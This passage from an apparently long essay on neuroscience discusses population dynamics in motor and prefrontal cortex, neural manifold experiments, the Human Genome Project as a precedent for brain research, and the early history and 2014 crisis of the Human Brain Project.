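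Rotation explains why a neuron's preference changes even though the rule governing the population's activity stays the same. Suppose preparation puts the population at (1, 0) for a leftward reach, (0, 1) for an upward one, (−1, 0) for a rightward one and (0, −1) for a downward one. A neuron whose firing follows the first coordinate initially prefers leftward reaches. After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the downward reach is at (1, 0), so the neuron prefers downward reaches. After a half turn, it prefers rightward ones.

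The theory also made a falsifiable prediction. If the motor cortex has fixed dynamics, its activity should rotate at about the same rate whether the arm moves quickly or slowly, whereas if neurons represent movement, their activity should unfold faster when the arm moves faster. In two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotation was larger for the fast reaches but slightly slower, at 8.8 radians a second compared with 9.8 for the slow reaches in one animal.

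Churchland and colleagues also showed that they could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle by adding two rotations together, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence, because they fitted two amplitudes, two phases and a constant separately for each kind of reach. It shows only that the brain could build muscle commands this way.

### How a monkey ignores irrelevant evidence

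The same approach gave a new account of decisions. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two monkeys to judge either the main direction or the main colour of dots moving on a screen. A cue indicated which to judge, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Many researchers expected the brain to filter out the irrelevant information before it reached the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and choice.

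The researchers combined 388 single neurons with 1,014 recordings that each mixed several cells, and found the directions in state space that corresponded to the choice, the motion and the colour. Irrelevant motion moved the activity along the motion direction about as far as relevant motion did. Strong irrelevant motion moved it further than moderate relevant motion, yet had almost no effect on what the monkey chose. This was evidence against early filtering, and the recordings also ruled out two other explanations of how the monkeys handled motion. The results for colour were clear in one monkey but ambiguous in the other.

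To find an explanation that worked, the team trained an artificial network on a similar task. They specified the correct answers but not how to reach them, and then examined how the trained network did it. Its stable states formed a line, which theorists call a line attractor. The network's position along the line recorded the evidence so far, and activity in any other direction soon faded. The cue determined what happened while it faded. A simplified version is

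d(choice)/d*t* = *k* × motion, d(motion)/d*t* = −motion,

where *k* is 1 when motion matters and 0 when it doesn't. A brief motion signal of size 1 fades in both cases, but when motion matters it leaves the choice shifted by 1, and otherwise it leaves no trace. The network did not change any connections to switch *k*. The cue moved its activity to another part of state space, where the same connections had a different effect.

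This is an account of an algorithm, so it comes closer to Marr's standard of understanding than most large recordings have. But the researchers found the algorithm in the artificial network, which only partly matched the monkeys. Motion and colour signals faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared, but lasted in the network. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity in this area first accumulates along a line and then rotates, so a single fixed choice direction cannot describe it.

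A later comparison of models casts more doubt on whether the monkeys' brains used the network's algorithm. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model to recordings of this area, one in which the cue changed the internal dynamics and one in which it slightly changed the inputs. Both kinds fitted equally well. Recordings from the areas that supply the inputs might distinguish between them, but experimenters learned from the model comparison how small an effect they would need to detect there.

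### Whether an animal can break the pattern

A pattern in a neural recording might be a constraint that the circuit imposes, or just a summary of what the animal happened to do. Researchers can test this with a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to the activity of recorded neurons. They choose how activity moves the cursor, so they can reward the animal for patterns it does not normally produce.

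Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from 85 to 91 channels in the motor cortex of two monkeys. Each day they found a 10-dimensional manifold that captured how the channels usually varied together, then changed the rule that converted neural activity into cursor movement. They made two kinds of change. Suppose two neurons always rise and fall together. If the cursor used to go right when both were active and now goes left, the monkey can succeed with its usual patterns. If the cursor now goes right only when the first neuron is more active than the second, the monkey needs a pattern outside its manifold.

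The monkeys regained good control in the 42 sessions with the first kind of change, but mostly did not in the 54 sessions with the second. The researchers made sure that both kinds were equally hard at the start and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons. When the original rule returned, the monkeys showed after-effects only after the first kind of change, which suggests that they had learned little from the second.

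These sessions lasted hours, and Sadtler and colleagues suggested that practice over several days might expand or reorient the manifold. Some of the same researchers reported in 2019 that monkeys could learn to produce new patterns over several days, so the manifold limits what a monkey can learn within hours but is not a permanent boundary.

Emily Oby and colleagues asked in 2025 whether monkeys could run a natural sequence of neural activity backwards. According to the equation for population dynamics, this would be very difficult. To move at −*f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), the network would need an input of −2*f*(*x*) at every point, half to cancel its own dynamics and half to reverse them. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the animals could not do it, even when a screen showed them what to do and they would be rewarded for doing it. Orsborn (2025) concluded more cautiously in *Neural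 populations are dynamic but constrained* that these dynamics cannot change rapidly.

Together, the two experiments provide better evidence for population dynamics than the rotations because the experiments involved interventions. They needed fewer than 100 channels to show that the manifold matters, but those channels had to record simultaneously because the cursor responded to the whole population at once.

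### Whether simple tasks make activity look simple

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, thought that a shortage of principled methods and theories was increasingly holding back attempts to draw simple concepts from complex data. They also questioned low-dimensional results, because a simple task can produce them whatever the brain is like. Suppose a monkey can reach in any direction, each reach takes 500 milliseconds, and the population's activity changes noticeably only when the direction differs by 45 degrees or the time by 100 milliseconds. The task then allows roughly 40 distinguishable states (8 directions × 5 time steps), so the activity cannot have many more than 40 dimensions, even if the laboratory records a million neurons.

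In that case, recording more neurons during the same task would reveal little, and researchers would learn more by making the task richer. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the same concern but adds that structured connections between neurons can also keep activity low-dimensional. The cursor experiments suggest that connections play some role, since the monkeys stayed close to their usual activity patterns even when departing from them would have brought more rewards.

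In vision, richer stimuli did reveal far more dimensions. In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. They showed each image at least twice and counted only the variation that repeated, which excludes random noise. According to *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, activity had about 30 dimensions when the mice saw 32 images, and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800. Researchers could not have learned this from a small recording, because the activity of 100 neurons can't have more than 100 dimensions.

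Even so, the answer depends on how one counts. *The fractal brain* describes how the *n*th component of these recordings held about 1/*n* as much variance as the first. If 1,000 components follow this rule exactly, the first ten hold about 39 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is only about 34. Researchers could therefore correctly call such activity either 34-dimensional or 1,000-dimensional. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found a similar decline in monkeys, though with only 166 neurons. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* argues that researchers need to go beyond the leading components to understand the whole visual code, because the others carry information too.

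High-dimensional activity can also come from just a few variables. In a population of 100 neurons that track which way an animal is facing, the participation ratio is 2 if each neuron's firing varies with the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction, and 99 if each neuron fires only within its own 3.6-degree slice. In both cases, the animal's heading alone determines the activity of every neuron. A group including Carandini and Harris has built an exactly solvable network whose dynamics reduce to a few variables but whose activity spreads over many dimensions. So Stringer's result does not refute the idea that brains compute with a few variables, but it shows that researchers cannot find those variables just by keeping the largest components.

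### Whether rotations are a by-product

Other critics accept that the activity rotates but doubt that this reveals much. *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, published in 2019, argued that rotations appear whenever neurons peak in a consistent order. If neuron A always peaks 50 milliseconds before neuron B, plotting one against the other produces a loop, because A's activity rises first, then B's, before A's falls and then B's. The analysis of reaching subtracts the average response, so a reach with weaker-than-average responses starts on the opposite side but loops in the same direction.

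Smoothness can cause a similar illusion. In "Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (2023), Maxwell Shinn proved that data with no oscillations can have principal components that oscillate, if the data are smooth or contain the same signal shifted in time. Almost all neural recordings have one of these properties, so an oscillating component may reveal as little about a brain's computation as the clock patterns did about the microprocessor's.

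Churchland and colleagues had run several controls. Neither shuffled data nor the recorded muscle activity rotated. They also simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, matched to the real ones in number, firing rate and noise, and found no consistent rotation. But the simulated neurons did not peak in a fixed order, so this simulation did not test the objection about timing.

Researchers later developed a stricter control, using artificial data that keep the smoothness of the real recordings and the correlations between neurons and between conditions, but are otherwise random. Recordings made during reaching fit a simple dynamical rule better than these artificial data do. This is fairly good evidence that smoothness alone does not explain the fit, but weaker evidence against timing as the explanation, because the artificial data do not preserve when each neuron's activity peaks.

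A fixed order of firing may itself need a dynamical explanation. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes the order to waves of activity that sweep across the cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* points to feedback from the moving arm. In two monkeys, activity in an area that receives sensation from the arm also rotated, at 1.0 and 1.7 turns a second, and the arm's movement rotated at 1.3 and 1.2. An artificial network that controlled a model arm produced rotations even without connections among its neurons.

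These results are a problem mainly for a strong version of the theory, in which the motor cortex runs almost by itself once preparation has set its starting point. In this version, as Yin and Andersen (2025) explain, the starting point alone determines the rest of the trajectory if outside inputs are negligible and the dynamics are stable. Churchland and colleagues had been more careful, writing that the loops responsible might run through the spinal cord and deeper brain areas. They also pointed out that feedback from the arm could not explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of rotation, because the hand has not moved yet. Researchers cannot tell from rotations alone where the dynamics come from, and would have to interrupt particular inputs during a reach.

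### The theory came before the recordings

Population dynamics is much older than the recordings that made it popular. In 1977 Shun-ichi Amari worked out how a sheet of neurons that excite their neighbours and inhibit more distant cells could hold a stable bump of activity. Hopfield's memory network followed in 1982. Around the same time, David Robinson and his colleagues were modelling how the brainstem keeps the eyes still, which requires a network that adds up brief commands to move and then holds the total. The line attractor does the same with evidence, and Mante and colleagues credit the idea to earlier theorists. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System* notes that researchers had also applied dynamical ideas to the spinal cord and movement control decades earlier.

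The recordings that revived these theories didn't have to be large either. Seven of Churchland and colleagues' nine datasets came from conventional single electrodes, with 469 neurons in all, and Mante and colleagues recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions. Both teams then combined the neurons into a population by aligning their responses to identical conditions. They relied more on repeated trials than on large numbers of neurons. The reaching data averaged 810 trials per neuron, and the researchers warned that such brief rotations were easy to miss with fewer trials. A laboratory in the 1980s might have found the rotations if it had thought to look for them.

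Simultaneous recording mattered much more for grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires at many places in a room, in a repeating triangular pattern. Because the pattern repeats, a group of these cells returns to the same joint activity when the animal walks far enough in one direction, and the same happens in a second direction. A surface that loops back on itself in two directions is a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. From 2006 on, theorists proposed attractor networks whose connections would hold the activity on such a surface.

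In "Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells" (2022), Richard Gardner, Erik Hermansen and colleagues recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in rats and found the torus, both while the rats moved and while they slept. The sleep result is stronger evidence for an attractor, because cells with repeating patterns would trace out a torus in a moving rat however they were wired, whereas a sleeping rat's surroundings cannot impose the shape. Pairs of cells had already provided some evidence for an attractor, but only a large simultaneous recording could show the whole surface during sleep, when experimenters have no record of the rat's position with which to line up cells from different sessions.

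Recordings did not produce the concept in any of these cases, but they did more than confirm it. Nobody had derived the rotations from attractor theory, and their discovery gave researchers a reason to apply dynamical ideas to an area where tuning curves had failed. The prefrontal recordings ruled out explanations that many researchers had found plausible, which led Mante and colleagues to look for another. Stringer's recordings corrected a common belief about how simple population activity is. These cases support a modest form of the data-first argument, that good data revive and reshape existing ideas. Vyas (2020) described the remaining challenge as finding out what population dynamics compute and how they drive behaviour, and Krakauer and other advocates of studying behaviour have asked the same questions.

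### Why a behaviour-first critic adopted the population view

Krakauer has embraced the population view. In "Two Views on the Cognitive Brain" (2021), he and the philosopher and neuroscientist David Barack contrasted two ways of explaining thought. One, named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains it through particular neurons that process signals and pass them along particular connections. The other, named after Hopfield, explains it through movement within spaces of population activity and changes from one space to another. Barack and Krakauer argued that only the second can provide the concepts needed to explain cognition, and that the identities and connections of individual neurons are secondary.

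This fits Krakauer's earlier objections better than it might seem. Even if many mechanisms could produce a behaviour, activity in two brains with different wiring might still move through the same kind of space. The idea that a line in that space stores evidence is also at least a proposal about computation, unlike the result of silencing a circuit, and experimenters can test it against behaviour.

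But a manifold can explain as little as the verbs he criticised in 2017. A researcher who writes that rotations "underlie" reaching still has to say what the rotations contribute, and knowing how many dimensions the activity has would not answer that. Mante and colleagues could interpret their axes because they had designed a task in which motion, colour and choice could vary separately.

The fly's compass also makes it hard to treat neurons and wiring as secondary. The theory of the compass began with a ring-shaped space of activity, as Barack and Krakauer would want. But several different networks could produce such a ring, so researchers had to identify particular cells and connections to find out how the fly produces it.

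## Whether the Human Genome Project is a fair model for brain research

Supporters of large brain projects can cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent. Between 1990 and 2003, this publicly funded international effort worked out the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in human DNA. It did not set out to test a hypothesis, and many biologists opposed it, but few now think it was a mistake. If neuroscience is where genetics was in 1990, researchers could reasonably collect the data first and expect explanations to follow.

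### What supporters wanted the comparison to show

After George Church had used the genome project to answer critics of the Brain Activity Map, the group behind the map predicted similar results for neuroscience. *The Brain Activity Map* (Alivisatos, Chun and colleagues, 2013) predicted that a concerted effort would make recording tools cheaper and more powerful, as the genome project had done for sequencing, and would bring similar economic benefits. In the Kavli Foundation's *The Brain Activity Map Project*, Church calls genetics in the 1980s "over-ripe" because it was not using advances in computing, and says neuroscience was now neglecting nanotechnology and synthetic biology. Paul Alivisatos, a nanoscientist, adds that nobody can make good models until they have collected the information.

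Alivisatos's remark bears most directly on whether data can come before theory, but the public heard more about economic returns. In his February 2013 State of the Union address, printed in Physics Today's *Science in the state of the union address* (2013), President Obama said that every dollar invested in mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy, then immediately turned to scientists who were mapping the brain. According to Knight Science Journalism, he repeated the figure in April when he announced the BRAIN Initiative.

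The number came from Battelle's *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011). Battelle, a research organisation in Ohio, estimated that genome sequencing and the industry around it generated $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010, and divided this by the $5.6 billion, in 2010 dollars, that the federal government had spent on the project. It estimated the output with a model that tracks money as it passes through the economy. If a laboratory pays a technician $50,000 and she spends $40,000 of it on rent and food, such a model can count both sums.

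*What is the Human Genome Worth?* (Drake, 2011) reports an economist's objection that the wages of the people who sequenced the genome are a cost of the project, not a benefit. *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* (Levitan, 2015) points out that Battelle counted spending only up to 2003 but benefits up to 2010. In 2013 Battelle raised its estimate of the benefits to $965 billion and put all federal spending, including later research, at $14.5 billion, which gives about $66 per dollar. The same update credited the benefits to the original project alone to produce a figure of $178 per dollar, which The Scientist reported in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* (2013).

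Even a reliable figure would not show that the genome project was the best use of the money, because that depends on what other research would have produced. One of the Battelle researchers told Drake that they had not examined that question. The return also has little to do with understanding, since an industry can grow by selling sequencing machines even if no one can explain what the sequences do.

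### Which objections came true

In February 1990 Martin Rechsteiner, a biochemist at the University of Utah, wrote to the head of NIH to oppose the Human Genome Project. Rechsteiner (1990) calculated that its $200 million a year could instead fund 1,000 ordinary research grants. He expected the project to train "armies of technicians" and provide no intellectual stimulation for young scientists. He also doubted that it would finish on time and thought most of the sequence was junk. In *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea*, a history published by the American genome institute, Utz counts 55 people at 33 institutions who sent letters of protest.

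Critics of the Human Genome Project were mostly wrong about its cost and how long it would take. Utz puts the final cost close to the planned $3 billion, and the project finished two years early. The biologist David Baltimore had estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology, this was about right for the technology of 1985, which improved much faster than he expected.

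The critics were partly right that the work was dull. Utz concedes that much of it was repetitive, but says the project also attracted mathematicians, engineers and lawyers. The critics were also right that only a small part of the genome, about 2 per cent, codes for proteins, but some of the rest helps control when genes are active. One of the letter-writers, Janet Stavnezer, later called the project "most important and wonderful".

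It is harder to say whether the project harmed small grants. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, when sequencing was at its busiest, so the project did not have to compete for a fixed sum. Utz says individual laboratories did most of the sequencing, largely on ordinary types of grant, but by the final years five large centres were producing most of it. Church himself said the project "didn't adequately embrace small science", according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2013).

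This history is a good reply to anyone who opposes a brain project because it looks too expensive or difficult. It is a weaker reply to Frégnac or Krakauer, who worry mainly that nobody knows how to interpret the data. Rechsteiner's objection to the genome project was different, since he knew how to read a gene but doubted that most of the genome was worth reading.

### A code that biologists could already read

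Biologists understood how genes encode proteins long before they could sequence a genome. Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. By 1966 biologists knew which amino acid, a building block of proteins, each three-letter word of the genetic code stands for. They had no fast way to sequence long stretches of DNA until 1977.

Biologists had worked out the genetic code through small experiments before the Human Genome Project. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made an artificial genetic message that repeated a single letter. When they added it to the contents of broken bacterial cells, it produced a chain of a single amino acid, which showed them which amino acid one word of the code stands for.

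Because researchers knew the genetic code, they could use raw DNA sequence straight away. For example, 3 of the 64 possible three-letter words mark the end of a protein. In a random sequence, the chance that 100 words in a row include no stop is (61/64)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.8 per cent, so a stretch that long without a stop is probably part of a gene. Human genes use the same code, but they come in shorter pieces and researchers need other clues to find them.

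Yuste suggested in 2017 that groups of neurons that act together could be the "codons" of the neural code, like the three-letter words of the genetic code. He said neuroscientists still had to identify such groups and test whether they were functional units. By his account, then, neuroscience had not reached the point that genetics reached in 1966.

The genome project cannot show that data can replace a conceptual breakthrough, because it came after one, the discovery of DNA's structure. Data did contribute to that discovery, since Watson and Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images of DNA. But they needed only a few good images that bore on a precise question, not an industrial programme of data collection.

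### Other differences between the projects

The genome project also had a clear end point. In 2004 its scientists could list the 341 gaps left in their sequence, and in 2022 another consortium published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y. Nobody can list what is missing from a record of brain activity in the same way, because even a complete recording of an animal's neurons during sleep doesn't show what those neurons would do while it hunts.

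DNA is a sequence written in four letters, so laboratories can check one another's work by reading the same stretch again. If a machine misreads one letter in 100, taking the majority of three independent readings lowers the error rate to about 3 in 10,000. But experimenters can't record the same moment in a brain twice, and by the next trial the animal may have learned something or grown tired.

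A single reference genome is useful to almost everyone because any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their DNA letters. The biologist Renato Dulbecco argued for the project partly as a collective resource, according to *Early Skirmishes*. Brains are harder to represent with a single reference. Researchers coined the word "connectome" by analogy with the genome, but *The evolution of Big Data in neuroscience and neurology* stresses how much connectomes differ between individuals. Researchers cannot even match most neurons in one mouse or human brain one to one with those in another of the same species.

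The genome project's laboratories also planned for reuse, agreeing in 1996 to release new sequence publicly, usually within a day. Alivisatos and colleagues wanted the same for recordings of brain activity, but these are harder to reuse. Outside researchers can interpret a stretch of DNA much as the laboratory that read it does, but to interpret a recording they also need to know what the animal was doing at the time.

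Finally, sequencing became much cheaper. Levitan reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 20,000-fold in little more than a decade, from about $100 million for the first one to $4,905 in 2014. At the rate Stevenson and Kording measured, the number of neurons that experimenters can record at once rises only three- or fourfold in that time.

Church told Xconomy (2013) that a separate NIH programme for new sequencing technology, which started in 2004 with $18 million a year, did far more to reduce sequencing costs than the genome project groups that had received $300 million a year to produce the sequence. He was arguing for a brain programme that would invest in technology from the start, so he had a reason to make this point. If he is right, the precedent supports developing cheaper instruments before paying for mass data collection.

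### What the sequence revealed that nobody had planned

Sequence data have nevertheless led to discoveries that the projects were not designed to make, including some that changed biologists' concepts. Many scientists had expected about 100,000 human genes. Gates, Gysi and colleagues (2021), in *A wealth of discovery built on the Human Genome Project*, show that the count of protein-coding genes levelled off at about 20,000, so the number of genes could not explain the complexity of the human body as many had assumed. *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics* (2021) reports that geneticists have found the genes responsible for more than 5,000 rare inherited diseases.

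A case from microbiology gives even stronger support for collecting data first. Francisco Mojica was trying to explain repeated sequences in microbial DNA that are separated by short, unique stretches. He searched public databases for those stretches and found that some matched viral DNA. In 2005 he proposed that microbes store pieces of past invaders as a kind of immune memory, and experiments confirmed this two years later. The repeats are now called CRISPR, and the system they belong to became the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool.

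Here a new concept came from data that others had collected for other purposes. But Mojica already had a puzzle to solve, and he could recognise the match because viral and microbial DNA use the same four letters. Neuroscientists would need data with a similar common language.

### Atlases of cell types

NIH's census of brain cells is the closest thing neuroscience has to a genome project. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so researchers separate the cells in a piece of brain and use sequencing machines to count the RNA copies from each gene in each cell. Software then groups cells with similar counts into types.

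In "A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain" (2023), Zizhen Yao and colleagues sorted about four million cells that had passed their quality checks into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters, and mapped where the types are in the brain. Another team, at the Broad Institute, independently found about 5,000 clusters. For the human brain, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sampled more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in three donors' brains, and found 461 broad clusters and 3,313 finer ones.

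Researchers making these atlases could tell when they had sampled every region. But the number of cell types in the mouse brain is 34 or 5,322, depending on how finely one divides them. Bilimoria (2013), in *Physical and Mathematical Principles of Brain Structure and Function Workshop*, records that neuroscientists planning for the BRAIN Initiative were already asking, "What is the definition of a cell type?" The atlases did not settle that question, though the same problem has not stopped progress in genetics. Gates and colleagues note that biologists still do not agree on where a gene starts and ends.

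Laboratories that did not help make the atlases can already use them to look up which genes distinguish the cells they study. They can then use DNA sequences that are active only in those cells to control the cells with optogenetics. But the atlases classify cells by their patterns of gene activity, and researchers still need experiments like these to find out what each type does.

### The gap between sequence and function

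Genetics has a similar gap, even with a complete sequence and a known code. Researchers look for the causes of common diseases with genome-wide association studies. They compare many people with and without a disease at about a million places in the genome, looking for letters that are more common in one group. A million tests at the usual one-in-twenty standard would give about 50,000 false positives, so researchers accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

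In 2007 such a study found that people with two copies of a common variant weighed, on average, about three kilograms more than people with none. The variant lies inside a gene called *FTO*, and many laboratories began studying how *FTO* affects weight. In 2014 and 2015 two teams reported that this stretch of DNA also controls other genes, including one several hundred thousand letters away. Researchers could not learn this from the genetic code, which specifies how cells turn genes into proteins but not when they switch genes on.

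Schizophrenia is harder still. A 2022 study of about 77,000 patients and 244,000 other people linked the disease to 287 regions of the genome, most of which have a very small effect. In 2025, Laramie Duncan and colleagues used the human cell atlas to look for the types of brain cell in which the implicated genes are most active, and found several kinds of neuron. This narrows the search, but it does not explain what those neurons do differently in people with schizophrenia.

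### Which kinds of brain data fit the model

Within brain research, the study of cell types fits the model of the Human Genome Project best. Laboratories everywhere can measure cell types in the same way, and the method depends on sequencing, so it has become cheaper as sequencing has.

Mapping the brain's wiring fits the genome model fairly well. Bilimoria reports that the 2013 workshop suggested imaging a whole mouse brain at a resolution of 20 nanometres as a milestone. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so this would take roughly 60 million billion points, or 60 petabytes at one byte each. The target is enormous, but a team would know when it had reached it. One map can also serve many purposes. For example, researchers have used the fly connectome to study feeding. A wiring map falls short of the genome because individuals differ and because researchers have no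 general code for working out a synapse's effect from its appearance.

Activity fits the genome model worst, because it depends on what the animal is doing and on its state. *In Silico* notes that a brain activity map covers a specific behaviour. A consortium could choose a standard set of conditions, but ten tasks, three levels of alertness and five stages of training would already require 150 recordings from each animal. A researcher who later wanted to know how hunger affects the same neurons would have to record them again.

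## What the Human Brain Project showed about large planned programmes

The leaders of the Human Genome Project could describe a finished sequence in advance. The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, also started with a goal that was easy to picture, a working human brain inside a computer, but it ended without producing one. A shortage of data, a shortage of theory or bad management could explain this, and the planners of the next large programme would draw a different lesson from each explanation.

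### From Blue Brain to a European flagship

Henry Markram became known for recording from pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat brain. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), using an IBM supercomputer. He first wanted to simulate a cortical column, a block of about 100,000 neurons in the rat's cortex that some researchers regard as a working unit. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* describes his frustration that tens of thousands of studies a year were doing so little to explain the brain or treat its disorders, including his son's autism. In a 2009 TED talk he proposed to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and said, "We can do it within 10 years."

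The European Commission was meanwhile looking for ambitious "flagship" projects that would help European industry catch up in computing and other technologies. In January 2013 a jury of 25 experts chose two of six finalists, Markram's project and one on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret, but at least one was a neuroscientist. Each project had a headline budget of about €1 billion over ten years, but the Commission expected to provide only about half. The rest had to come from "partnering projects", which scientists would fund through national agencies and other sources.

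Frégnac, who took part in the first phase, wrote in 2023 that most participants had thought the promised full simulation unlikely within ten years. Markram himself had told *Science* in 2011 that he was building "a facility to build brain models". The grant proposal was also more cautious than the TED talk. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the proposal as aiming to build a computing infrastructure for brain research and only "ultimately" to emulate what the brain can do.

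### What Markram was betting on

Markram was responding to a real problem. Neuroscientists were publishing more than 100,000 papers a year, on everything from genes to behaviour, and nobody could combine all the results. Markus Christen, who sat on the project's independent ethics committee, argued in *The billions for the brain battle* that simulations could become "integrators" of this knowledge and "lenses" that help researchers decide what to look for in real brains.

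The plan was for researchers to build a model from what they knew about each type of neuron, use general rules to estimate what nobody had measured, and compare the model with experiments they had not used to build it. Nature's *Head start* (2013) describes the original idea as a simulation with no preconceptions about how the circuits might organise themselves. If the model behaved like a real brain, researchers would have reproduced the brain's function from its parts without first needing a theory of that function. If it did not, they would know that something was missing. Frégnac quotes Markram as saying that, in the worst case, they could conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough".

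A mismatch is good evidence that something is missing, but it often doesn't show what. If the neurons in a simulation fire twice as often as real ones, the excitatory synapses may be too strong, the inhibitory synapses too weak, or the connections too numerous. A modeller can correct the firing rate by adjusting any of these, so the model may end up matching the experiment for the wrong reason.

By November 2013 the planners had partly accepted this kind of criticism. One of the project's 15 subprojects would study how people and animals carry out mental tasks, and its findings would guide the simulation. The plan therefore included some theory of the brain's tasks, but only for a short time.

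### The 2015 reconstruction of rat cortex

The best test of the bet came from Blue Brain. In 2015 Markram and about 80 colleagues published "Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry" in *Cell*. The paper describes a digital version of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

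The team did not have enough data to copy a real piece of tissue. They sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape and layer, which gave 55 × 55 = 3,025 possible pairings of sending and receiving types, and experimenters had measured the connections for only a small fraction of these. So the team filled a virtual block with digital copies of neurons they had traced, found where the branches came close together, and kept enough of these contacts to match the density of synapses in real cortex. The resulting model was statistically plausible but did not map the cortex of any actual rat.

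The simulation reproduced a range of results from brain slices and living animals, although the team had not adjusted it to fit them. It also switched sharply between synchronised and unsynchronised activity when the team changed conditions such as the calcium level. They suggested that the cortex might use this switch to process information in different ways.

Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who proposed their rule about how much detail to include when reviewing this work, argued that much of the model's detail probably made no difference to some of its main predictions. Frégnac explains that some of the settings that made the network more or less excitable came from simple formulas for how synapses release their chemicals, rather than emerging from the detailed circuit. He adds that Blue Brain took travelling waves of activity as an encouraging sign, but other large models had already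 produced such waves, whether or not their neurons were realistic. The waves are therefore not evidence that the details matter.

The team had shown that they could simulate realistic tissue from incomplete data and that it behaved like real tissue in several ways. It was much harder to judge whether function had emerged, because the simulated activity was not connected to perception or behaviour, and nobody had said what this piece of cortex was supposed to compute.

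### The open letter of 2014

By then the European project had already been through a crisis. In spring 2014 its three-person executive committee, which Markram led, announced plans for the second phase that would sharply cut back experimental neuroscience, end research on non-human primates, and drop the cognitive neuroscience subproject from the core. The 18 scientists who led research in that subproject resigned, including its director, Stanislas Dehaene.

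On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They thought understanding the brain deserved a large public investment, but said the project's approach was too narrow and the project was "not on course". They asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the review could not meet their conditions, they wanted the money to go to neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants to individual investigators. If the Commission refused, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge colleagues not to apply either. This was a serious threat because those projects were supposed to supply about half the budget. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

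Two months later, Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, set out the scientific case in more detail. Gilles Laurent, of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, had signed the letter. Frégnac and Laurent complained that researchers had no detailed connectome to guide the simulations and no common format for combining data collected under different conditions. "Most importantly", they wrote, the simulations had no biological hypotheses to test. They thought the project was turning into an expensive exercise in database management. They rejected supporters' comparison with the Human Genome Project because the genome project had started with well-defined goals. They suggested that the Commission could remove neuroscience from the project and rename it, split it in two, or restore the experimental work under new management.

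According to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*, the project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" by a letter they thought divided the field. But they accepted that the signatories had important concerns and invited them to discuss the science directly. The Commission said it was confident the project could meet the objections.

### Mediation and a change of direction

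In September 2014 the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. All but two agreed with the critics on almost every point. At least one member, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, had signed the critics' letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral, but its findings about management were specific. Markram and two other scientists controlled the board of directors, and so controlled how money reached 112 institutions. He and several other board members made funding decisions that benefited their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the boards that were supposed to advise him.

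In their scientific advice, published in March 2015, the mediators recommended that the project set concrete goals it could reach in the time it had, pursue fewer activities, bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, and open part of its budget to outside researchers. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they also wanted the project to break the simulation into smaller, better-defined problems.

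The board had already voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015), and a larger board took over. The project restored cognitive neuroscience and put more effort into tools that other scientists could use. In 2016 it launched six computing platforms for work such as brain simulation and robotics, and later combined them into one service, EBRAINS. Markram continued to lead Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding.

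### What the project produced

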